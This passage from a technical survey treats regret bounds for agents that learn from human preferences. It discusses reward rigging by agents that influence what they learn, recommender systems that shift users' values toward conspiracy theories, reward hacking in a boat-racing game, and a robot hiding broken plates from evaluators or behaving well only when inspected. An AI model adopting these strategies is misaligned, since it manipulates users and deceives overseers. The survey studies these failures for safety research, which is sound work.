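When agents observe numerical rewards, theorists have bounded dynamic regret in full decision processes as well. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) cites an algorithm whose regret grows like T^(3/4) even when it isn't told how much the environment varies. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that restart their learning as rewards and transitions change. There appears to be no published bound on dynamic regret for agents that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction doesn't directly provide one, because it reuses old answers that may be out of date.

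Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, come closest. At each step, their agent shows a user two options, and the pair also affects the next state. Preferences may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the loss depends on Borda scores. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the best achievable regret is of order

$$\min\left\{HT,\ (H^3 N K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}\right\}$$

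up to logarithms, for T episodes of H steps, N states and K options. With ten steps, 100 states and ten options, the second term is the smaller one after 1,000 episodes. But this can't be a bound on dynamic regret, which would be linear under arbitrary change.

Other work covers parts of the problem. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows feedback on whole trajectories to deviate from the true reward by a limited total amount, but it assumes the reward stays fixed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The modified method multiplies the weight of each comparison by a factor γ for every time step since the person answered. With γ = 0.99, an answer from 100 steps ago has a weight of 0.37. A smaller γ reduces the influence of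 outdated answers faster but leaves less data to learn from.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses numerical feedback to learn which aspects of product reviews matter to a user whose interests drift. It bounds regret for a substitute loss built from the feedback and the review sentences the agent itself chose. Low regret on that loss doesn't guarantee that the user finds the summaries useful.

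### Changes the agent doesn't cause

All of these dynamic regret bounds take the changes as given. The benchmark is the best option under the preferences people actually had in each round, even if different actions by the agent would have led to different preferences.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all changes in advance, from an adaptive one, which reacts to the learner. It cites a proof by Auer and Chiang that adaptive adversaries are harder to handle in ordinary bandits. Against an adaptive adversary, no algorithm can combine regret of order log T for fixed distributions with regret of order √T for adversarial losses. If an agent's recommendations shape its users' tastes, S and V also depend on what it recommends, so a bound in terms of S or V doesn't limit its regret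 in advance.

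## What if the agent's own actions change the reward it learns?

An agent that shapes people's tastes can gain reward by doing so. Armstrong and colleagues study this problem for an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, over a single lifetime.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

The agent's life consists of n actions, each followed by an observation, and the complete record is a history h. A reward-learning process ρ gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The agent picks the policy π with the highest expected score under the reward function it will have learned by the end:

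$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The agent can raise V either by scoring higher on a given reward function or by bringing about a history from which it will learn a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so she scores 10 if she learns the banker reward and 1 if she learns the doctor reward. If she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she asks her mother and scores 10, but she learns nothing, because her choice of parent determined her reward function.

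Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward | What she learns | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever reward is right. The child still asks her mother, because she compares 9 with 1.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each move subtracts 0.1 from the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent asked her first and then fetched the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker reward, but the learning process assigned that reward only after the agent had asked. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent never asked. It remained undecided between the two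 rewards and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. The agent could have predicted that the answer would be "doctor", and under the doctor reward taking the money scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

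$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

to be the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. The sum averages whole functions, so a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions gives each history the average of its two scores.

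Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what she believes about her parents. If she knows that they agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, since either parent would give the same answer. If each answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because she has a 50% chance of each reward whomever she asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the reward depends on whom she asks and not just on facts about the parents. If she knows in advance what each parent will say, and they disagree, the process is riggable.

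An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess as a colour chosen by coin toss and is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward but not the colour, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

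### Two theorems

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a reward-learning process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy is certain to do worse than another policy under every candidate reward. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another function, preserves mixtures, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

To prove that riggability leads to such a sacrifice, take the last point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Then relabel the rewards so that they give these scores:

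| | Score after a | Score after a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, expected after a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, expected after a′ | −1 | 0 |

The agent compares 1 with 0 and takes a, although a′ is better by 1 in both rows.

For the converse, suppose the process is unriggable but the optimal policy is certain to score lower than some other policy under every candidate reward function. For each reward function, we can pick a threshold between the two policies' scores. Both policies lead to the same expected reward function, so the expected threshold is also the same for both. The other policy's expected score is above this threshold and the optimal policy's is below it, which contradicts the optimal policy being optimal.

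The second theorem states that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments, but the probabilities of all observations stay the same. In an unriggable process, each new observation shifts the expected reward function by an amount that averages to zero, whatever the agent does. The proof constructs one environment for each way of fixing in advance how the world would respond to every sequence of actions. The reward function in each environment is the initial expectation plus all the shifts, including those for actions the agent never takes. Given any history, the shifts for untaken actions average to zero, which leaves the original process's expected reward function after that history.

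For instance, when the parents' answers are independent, the reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the average of their rewards is the banker reward.

This theorem doesn't make unriggable processes safe. An unriggable process and its uninfluenceable counterpart have the same expectations, so they lead to the same behaviour, and the chess agent still loses on purpose. The counterpart is uninfluenceable only because the construction treats the coin toss after a swap and the coin toss without one as two separate facts about the world.

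### What it would take to build one

An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If it is told instead to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but that reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

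The counterfactual agent maximises the reward it would have learned by following a default policy, which the designer picks. In the grid experiment the default was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

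The researchers give their agent the relevant probabilities, but outside a grid it would need a model good enough to predict what people would have said in a situation that never occurred. Someone would also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definitions in an unintended way, which the researchers don't attempt to solve.

### When people themselves change

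The counterfactual method relies on the default policy leading to the right answer. But if people's values can change, it may be unclear which answer is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with Dynamic Reward Markov decision processes (DR-MDPs). These add a variable θ to an ordinary Markov decision process to represent the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) lets an action change the person's cognitive state as well as the world, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward as judged by a person in cognitive state θ.

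In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100, and he reverts if the system does nothing. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0. A system that shows him conspiracy theories at all ten steps scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 if each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, but −1,000 if every step is scored by his original preferences. No policy is best under both his original reward function and the conspiracy theorist's.

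Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences people if their reward functions evolve differently than they would have under an inactive system. They prove that an agent that maximises real-time reward will cause a permanent change from one reward function to another if its planning horizon is long enough and it can earn more after the change than the best average reward available without it. Shorter horizons don't reliably prevent influence. For example, clickbait earns reward immediately and damages trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead always chooses it.

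They then compare eight objectives that such a system could maximise.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views and can still lead to harmful influence |
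| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still lead to influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if the system doesn't alter how they change | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
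| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still lead to influence |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, since his original self objects to any exposure.

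They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to maximising real-time reward. Standard training of language models on human feedback resembles maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. This could help explain why the models flatter users.

The comparison assumes that the system already knows every reward function and how people change, so better learning wouldn't resolve the conflict. The mathematics can't resolve it either, because many people would approve of the influence if the example had the same numbers but were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories.

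### Why regret misses the problem

Regret in each round depends on the preferences people have at the time, so the system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist has a regret of 100 in the first step and none afterwards, because by then he wants what it shows him. A system that leaves him alone has no regret at all, so over a long run regret barely distinguishes the two systems.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identify the flaw in the benchmark. Let f_t be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the agent's actions x₁, …, x_t. Ordinary regret against a fixed action y is the expected value of

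$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second term is the loss from switching to y in round t after a past that the agent itself created. An agent can therefore keep its regret low by provoking conditions in which every alternative does badly too. Policy regret instead compares the agent with what would have happened if it had played y all along:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(y,\dots,y)\right].$$

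Suppose that choosing action A in the first round causes a loss of 1 in every later round, and that all other losses are 0. No later action changes the loss, so ordinary regret is zero. If the agent chooses between A and one other action by coin toss in the first round, its expected policy regret over a million rounds is about 500,000. For any algorithm, some environment of this kind makes policy regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

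Sublinear policy regret is possible if the environment reacts only to the current action and the last m. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm with regret R(J) over J rounds and make it hold each choice for a batch of τ rounds, where τ exceeds m. Earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds of a batch, so policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

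If R(J) is of order √J, a batch length of order T^(1/3) gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With R(J) = √J, a million rounds, m = 10 and batches of 100 rounds, the bound is about 110,000.

However, policy regret leaves open whether to score the agent by Bob's current ratings or his original preferences. Bob's ratings depend only on the system's previous action, so m = 1 and the theorem applies once we rescale the rewards. Always showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 per step in the long run, and doing nothing earns 0. An agent with sublinear policy regret under his current ratings must therefore show him conspiracy theories in almost every round, but this behaviour has linear regret under his original preferences.

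### Bounds for agents that change their environment

Several later results compare the agent's performance with what other behaviour would actually have produced. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, study a bandit where each pull of an arm changes the expected losses of all arms by fixed, unknown amounts. For example, watching a horror film may make viewers tire of horror, while watching a comedy may restore their interest. The benchmark is the best sequence of actions from the start. The loss in each round can grow in proportion to time, so the largest possible regret over T rounds is of order T².

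The standard optimistic algorithm comes close to that maximum, with regret of order T²/log²T in the worst case. In the worst-case example, pulling the better arm raises the losses of both arms, but the agent sees only the loss of the arm it pulls. Its outdated estimate of the worse arm's loss is then too low, so it keeps returning to that arm. Sato and Ito avoid this by lowering each old estimate by 1 for every round since the arm was last pulled, because a loss can fall by at most 1 per round. With K arms, regret is then of order KT log T.

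In the worst case, any algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the effects of an uninformed first pull may never fade. In the example that proves this, the lowest possible total loss over 10,000 rounds is 12.5 million, and one wrong first pull adds 2,500. The upper bound on the new algorithm's regret is about 900,000 in this example. This guarantees that its total loss is within about 7% of the lowest possible, but not that its average regret tends to zero.

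Agarwal and Brown (2022) study recommender systems whose users' preferences depend on what they chose before. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, they prove regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds against a restricted set of item mixtures. To learn how preferences change, their algorithm first steers the user's history to a series of chosen mixtures and measures how the user's choices respond at each. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) extends the approach to users who gradually forget. If their memory is short compared with T, regret is sublinear against nearly every mixture of items. In both papers, the rewards are the platform's, so low regret doesn't show that users are better off.

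Performative reinforcement learning covers full decision processes in which rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one in the environment it creates, and performatively optimal if it does at least as well in that environment as any other policy would in the environment that other policy would create. For Bob, always showing conspiracy theories and never showing them are both stable, but always showing them is optimal by his current ratings.

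Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give what they describe as the first algorithm that reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. It requires the environment to respond smoothly to the policy and every state to receive at least a fixed share of visits. The objective must also include a bonus for random behaviour large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The more strongly the environment responds, the larger this bonus has to be, which moves the benchmark further from the reward itself.

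Stability requires fewer assumptions. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, and proves that a local measure of instability shrinks like 1/√T however abruptly the environment responds. This measure weights possible improvements by how often the agent's own policies visit each state, so it can miss a much better policy that would visit other states. Global stability accounts for such policies, but its guarantee has a floor that more data can't remove. The floor depends on ε, a limit on how much the transition probabilities can vary between policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.01 and constants set to one, the upper bound on the floor is 9 out of a possible 10, and the lower bound is 0.09.

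Developers who repeatedly retrain a language model on fresh feedback face a similar problem. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the known conditions for fast convergence to a stable reward model generally do not hold in this setting, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it.

### Is uninfluenceability the right requirement?

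One objection to requiring an unriggable learning process is that it conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to correct, though they don't propose a specific one.

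Shielding the reward from the agent's influence would lock in people's present views if the agent used only their initial preferences, but an uninfluenceable process can also use the preferences people would have developed without the agent. This still leaves out education and therapy, where influence may be the whole purpose, as Carroll and colleagues point out. A tutor required to use an uninfluenceable process could never count a love of mathematics it had inspired in a student as a reason to teach more of it. ParetoUD would allow such influence only if every possible self of the student rated the teaching at least as highly as no teaching.

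More seriously, an uninfluenceable learning process doesn't stop the agent from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A reward fixed by his initial ambition is uninfluenceable, and an agent that maximises it will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate that life at −10 per step. The agent gains nothing by altering what it learns, but it still changes him because doing so is part of achieving the goal it learned. Preventing this requires a separate constraint on the agent's effects on people. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, however, banning the agent from altering how preferences evolve leaves inaction as the only optimal policy.

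## How wrong can the feedback be before the guarantees fail?

Even if an agent has no effect on what people want, they can misjudge what it did. Most of the theorems so far allow for mistakes only if all the answers come from a single source with a consistent reward, a known link function gives the chance of each mistake, and mistakes in different rounds are independent. Such mistakes average out. But if a taxi passenger marks down every ride taken in the rain, whoever drives, the agent grows more confident in the wrong reward as it collects more answers.

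### Labels flipped at random

Extra noise of a known size does the least damage. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study noise that people add on purpose to keep their opinions private. Each person reports their true preference with probability α and the opposite otherwise. Here α = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and a smaller ε means more privacy. If a person prefers the first answer with probability p, they report that preference with probability

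$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (2\alpha - 1)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Every probability moves towards one half by the same factor without crossing it, so an option that beat all the others still does. Since the agent knows α, it can fit this formula to the reports and recover the original preferences.

Randomly flipping labels slows learning, because n labels that are each correct with probability α are only as informative as about (2α − 1)²n labels that are always correct. With ε = 1, people report truthfully 73% of the time, and the agent needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons as it would if they always did. With ε = 0.1, they report truthfully 52.5% of the time, and it needs about 400 times as many.

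The regret bound grows by the same factor. It is of order log T/(2α − 1)² for the penalised objective used with language models. The bound covers only one of the two answers in each round, and it assumes a Bradley–Terry model with the true reward among the candidates. Wu, Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the online algorithm is often impossible to run in practice when there are many candidate rewards.

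They therefore tested only a version that learns from a fixed dataset, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. Its win rate was 53.0% for ε = 0.1, 55.4% for ε = 0.5 and 60.7% for ε = 2, compared with 53.8% for the model before this training. Direct preference optimisation on uncorrupted labels reached 70.4%, but that is a different method, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

The agent needs to know α. If it takes the reports at face value, it misjudges the differences between scores, as it would if it used the wrong temperature in the logistic curve. With ε = 1, an option that scores 1 more than some baseline seems to score 0.43 more, and one that scores 3 more seems to score 0.89 more. A 40% chance of the better option, with the baseline otherwise, is worth 1.2 more than the baseline on average, which is better than a certain gain of 1. The agent values that chance at 0.36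 and the certain gain at 0.43, so it chooses the certain gain.

### A budget for systematic error

Shi, Liang, Shroff and Swami allow for errors that don't average out in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of K episodes, the agent runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each report which trajectory was better. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with probability p⋆_k, which follows from the true reward and a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability p^m_k instead. Sources may err in different ways, and their errors may depend on everything that has happened so far, but each source's total deviation must stay within a budget ω:

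$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| p_k^m - p_k^\star \right| \le \omega.$$

A source that is off by 0.1 in 200 episodes uses up a budget of 20, and so does one that is off by 0.002 in each of 10,000 episodes. Regret is the shortfall, by the ideal judge's standard, in the agent's chance of beating the reference policy. (As with the samplers in SE-POPO, a small shortfall can hide a large loss of reward if the reference policy is weak.)

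If the agent knows the transition probabilities and the score is linear in d features, Shi and colleagues prove regret of at most order

$$d\sqrt{K/M} + d\,\omega,$$

up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the larger of √(K/M) and ω in the worst case. Asking more sources reduces the random noise in the average answer, but it doesn't remove errors that all the sources share.

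With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 20, and with d and all constants set to one, the upper bound on regret is 50 + 20 = 70 and the lower bound is 50. An optimistic agent that pools the answers and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which is 2,000 here. With 25 sources, both terms of the upper bound would be 20, and adding more sources would bring little improvement.

### Why weighting the answers helps

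Ignoring the errors is so costly because an answer has the most influence when the agent has few others like it. If 100 earlier comparisons involve the same feature, one wrong answer barely changes the estimate, but if there are none, it determines the estimate. In a linear model, errors with a total of ω can shift the estimated value of an option by up to about ω times the uncertainty norm from the proof of Pacchiano and colleagues. These norms add up to about √(dK) over K rounds, so the product is about ω√(dK). The agent's confidence set also allows only for random noise. Biased answers can push the true preferences outside the set, and optimism may then lead the agent to repeat a bad choice many times. (For the claim that regret can really be this high, the paper relies on earlier work on corrupted linear bandits.)

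The remedy is to give less weight to answers about unfamiliar comparisons. For each comparison, the algorithm takes the largest squared disagreement between its current estimate and any other candidate still in the confidence set. It divides this by their accumulated disagreement about earlier comparisons, plus a constant, and rescales the result to get a number U. The answer then receives a weight of

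$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(1, U)}}.$$

A familiar comparison gets full weight, while one with U = 9 gets one third. The weight limits how far a single answer can move the estimate. It doesn't depend on whether the answer looks wrong, which the agent couldn't judge. In the proof, each source error is multiplied by the agent's estimation error for the same comparison. The weights cap that estimation error, so the total damage grows in proportion to ω without the factor of √K.

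The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true ω exceeds that limit, the theorem guarantees only the trivial bound of K. Shi and colleagues suggest setting the limit to √(K/M), which is 50 in the example. This choice leaves the order of the regret unchanged when the true ω is smaller. The agent can't check whether ω is below the limit, because it never observes the ideal judge's probabilities.

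If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term of order √(H²d³K), where d now counts the features of the environment. With ten steps and ten features, this term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until K passes 100,000. Extra sources don't reduce it, because they provide no new data about the environment.

### When the errors never stop

Suppose the agent has two actions. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin, so the agent learns nothing however many sources it has. The sources deviate from the ideal judge by Δ only when the agent picks the better action, so their total deviation is at most ΔK. If the better action is assigned at random, the agent picks the worse one half the time on average and loses ΔK/2. Setting Δ = ω/K gives a total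 deviation of at most ω and an average loss of ω/2.

Regret therefore grows in proportion to K if ω does. The table compares a fixed budget of 20 with a budget of 0.002 per episode, again for four sources and with constants set to one. The "weighted" columns give the upper bound, and the "ignored" columns give the worst-case rate for the agent that treats answers as unbiased.

| Episodes | ω = 20, weighted | ω = 20, ignored | ω = 0.002K, weighted | ω = 0.002K, ignored |
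|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 | 2,000 | 70 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 520 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 5,020 | 200,000 | 205,000 | 100 million |

With weighting and a proportional budget, the bound on the average loss levels off at 0.002 per episode. The regret is linear, but a loss this small may be acceptable. An agent that ignores the errors can lose the maximum of 1 in every episode. However, the weighted bound grows in proportion to d, the number of features, so with ten features and an average error of 0.05 it allows a loss of 0.5 per episode.

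Shi and colleagues motivate their model with annotators who disagree about style and with flawed reward models. Such flaws tend to last, and the error budget ω is badly suited to them because it has to hold whatever policies the agent runs. If a source misjudges even one repeatable comparison by 0.1, an agent could repeat that comparison 10,000 times, so ω must be at least 1,000. The budget better fits errors that fade, such as those of labellers who are still learning their guidelines.

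### Corruption without a limit

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent whose observed numerical reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one of their examples, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In another, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

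They prove that without any restriction on the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. If a state's true reward is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption in the second world makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps add up to t:

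$$G + G^- = t.$$

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's average regret over the two worlds is

$$\frac{(M - G) + (t - m - G^-)}{2} = \frac{M - m}{2}.$$

An agent's regret in at least one of the possible worlds is no smaller than its average regret across them. If the best policy could earn 1,000 in 1,000 steps and the worst could earn nothing, any agent has a regret of at least 500 in one of the worlds. A robot could avoid the shower in case the reward there is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward may be the corrupt one.

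Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues consider an environment without traps, where the agent can stay in any state it likes and high rewards are common. Suppose it has 100 states with true rewards from 0.01 to 1, of which at most two are corrupt. A Bayesian agent visits every state, uses the observations to estimate the true rewards, and settles in the state with the highest estimate. But the same observations could come from a world where that state really pays 0.01 and the state that seemed worst pays 1. There the agent loses 0.99 per step forever, even though it was trying to maximise the true reward. (This is a worst case, and an agent whose prior makes such worlds rare can still do well on average.)

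Two corrupt states can use up any fixed budget ω, because the agent may stay in one of them. Errors that depend on the state are therefore worse than random ones. An agent that maximises observed reward seeks out the states where the error inflates that reward most.

### Two ways to regain a guarantee

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other reports to check an inflated reading against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, where the agent can also receive reports about other states. For example, someone could tell a robot in the kitchen how much reward showering gives. They assume that whether a report is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it, and that at most q states corrupt reports. The agent can then learn the true reward of any state that it can receive reports about from a state known not to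 corrupt them, or from more than 2q states, since at most q of those reports are wrong and a majority vote gives the right answer.

Under these conditions, and without traps, the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward has sublinear regret. The proof relies on a random walk, so its bound on the time needed to learn the rewards is too large to be of practical use. With 100 states, ten actions and states up to five steps apart, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps.

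The assumption suits faulty sensors better than faulty judgement. A supervisor who overrates the shower will overrate it from the kitchen too, so the majority vote will be wrong. Learning from a person's actions can also fail. In one of the paper's examples, the agent may be misreading what the person does in one of two states. The agent concludes that the person wants to be in that state, so it stays there forever and incurs the largest possible regret.

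Their other method, quantilisation, needs no extra feedback. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. If at least a share 1 − δ of all states qualify and a share x of all states is corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most x/(1 − δ). Every other qualifying state really pays at least δ, so the average reward is at least

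$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{x}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best choice, δ = 1 − √x, gives an average loss of at most 1 − (1 − √x)². This bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are.

Random choice helps because the corrupt states may be the ones that look best. Adding random actions to an agent that maximises observed reward doesn't have this effect. If one action leads to an honest state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, most random actions lead to the corrupt state, whereas a quantilising agent picks each state with equal probability.

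Regret under quantilisation can grow linearly, and the bound requires good states to be common. Where the agent can't stay in one place, the method has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. Everitt and colleagues present that version only as a theoretical device.

### Sources that gain from misreporting

Some sources may give wrong answers because it benefits them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation service that asks workers whether a road is congested. Each worker reports a probability, and road sensors later show whether the road was congested. The service averages the reports, giving more weight to workers who have been more accurate in the past. Workers want as much weight as possible, and may misreport to get it.

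A standard rule called Hedge multiplies a worker's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is the learning rate. This rewards exaggeration. With η = 1, a worker who is 70% sure of congestion maximises their expected weight by reporting about 81%. Hao and Duan instead multiply the weight by

$$1 - \alpha\,(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

where α is now a step size. The expected weight depends only on the expected squared error, which is lowest when the worker reports their true belief. For the worker who is 70% sure, it is 0.21 with an honest report and 0.22 with a report of 80%.

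For N workers and T rounds, the service's total squared error provably exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N/2). With 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 420, or 0.042 per round. A modified rule also has regret of order √T when the service can ask only one worker per round. The median report can have linear regret because it doesn't give full weight to the most accurate worker. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement between workers can also have linear regret, because they reward workers for siding with the majority.

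The improvement over Hedge may be small in practice. For 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, the regret proof uses a step size of about 0.019. At that step size, Hedge would give the same worker an incentive to report only 70.2%.

The same algebra also bounds regret for any reports, honest or not, if regret is measured against the worker whose reports turn out best. So if one worker is accurate and honest, the service does nearly as well as that worker, even if the other 49 lie. No such result is possible in the setting of Shi and colleagues, where all the sources can make the same error without anyone finding out.

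The difference is that the service eventually learns the truth. If this check is wrong with probability up to 5%, the bound on average regret per round rises by 0.1, which is more than twice the original bound of 0.042. Nobody can look up afterwards which of two essays a reader should have preferred, so the mechanism doesn't apply to most of the judgements used to train language models. It also depends on workers caring only about their weight. A shop owner might report honestly for months to gain weight, then use it to get drivers sent past the shop.

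### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An honest and careful evaluator can still give biased answers if they cannot see some of the agent's behaviour. Suppose a household robot breaks a plate. Leaving the pieces on the floor has a true score of −2, and hiding them in a cupboard has a true score of −3. The evaluator sees only a photo of the floor and gives a clean floor a score of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who saw everything would prefer hiding the pieces 27% of the time, but this evaluator prefers it 88% of the time.

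The deviation is about 0.61 per comparison, or 6,100 over 10,000 comparisons. Neither weighting nor extra evaluators who see the same photo can correct an error this large. A more suspicious evaluator doesn't help much. If the evaluator assumes that one clean floor in five conceals broken pieces, the apparent score of a clean floor falls to −0.6. The evaluator still prefers hiding 80% of the time, and also marks down robots that really cleaned up.

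Occasional inspections can restore the usual assumptions. Everitt and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which a supervisor sometimes evaluates a situation carefully under conditions known to be safe. If someone opens the cupboard in a random 5% of episodes and the agent learns only from comparisons between inspected episodes, those comparisons are unbiased, but the agent needs about 20 times as many episodes to collect a given number of them. Adding the uninspected comparisons at face value would bring the bias back, because hiding would win about 85% of the time in the combined data. The inspections must also be unpredictable, or the agent can behave well in the episodes it expects someone to inspect and hide the pieces in the rest.

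## What can be guaranteed when the human is also learning and acting?

So far, the person giving feedback has known what they want, even if they sometimes report it wrongly. But people often find out what they like only by trying things. Someone arranging a new desk may try several layouts before settling on one, and the early choices reveal little about which will suit them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps such a person.

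In each round, the human suggests one of N arms, based on the arms pulled and rewards received so far. The robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward, so it learns only from the suggestions. Regret is defined as in an ordinary bandit.

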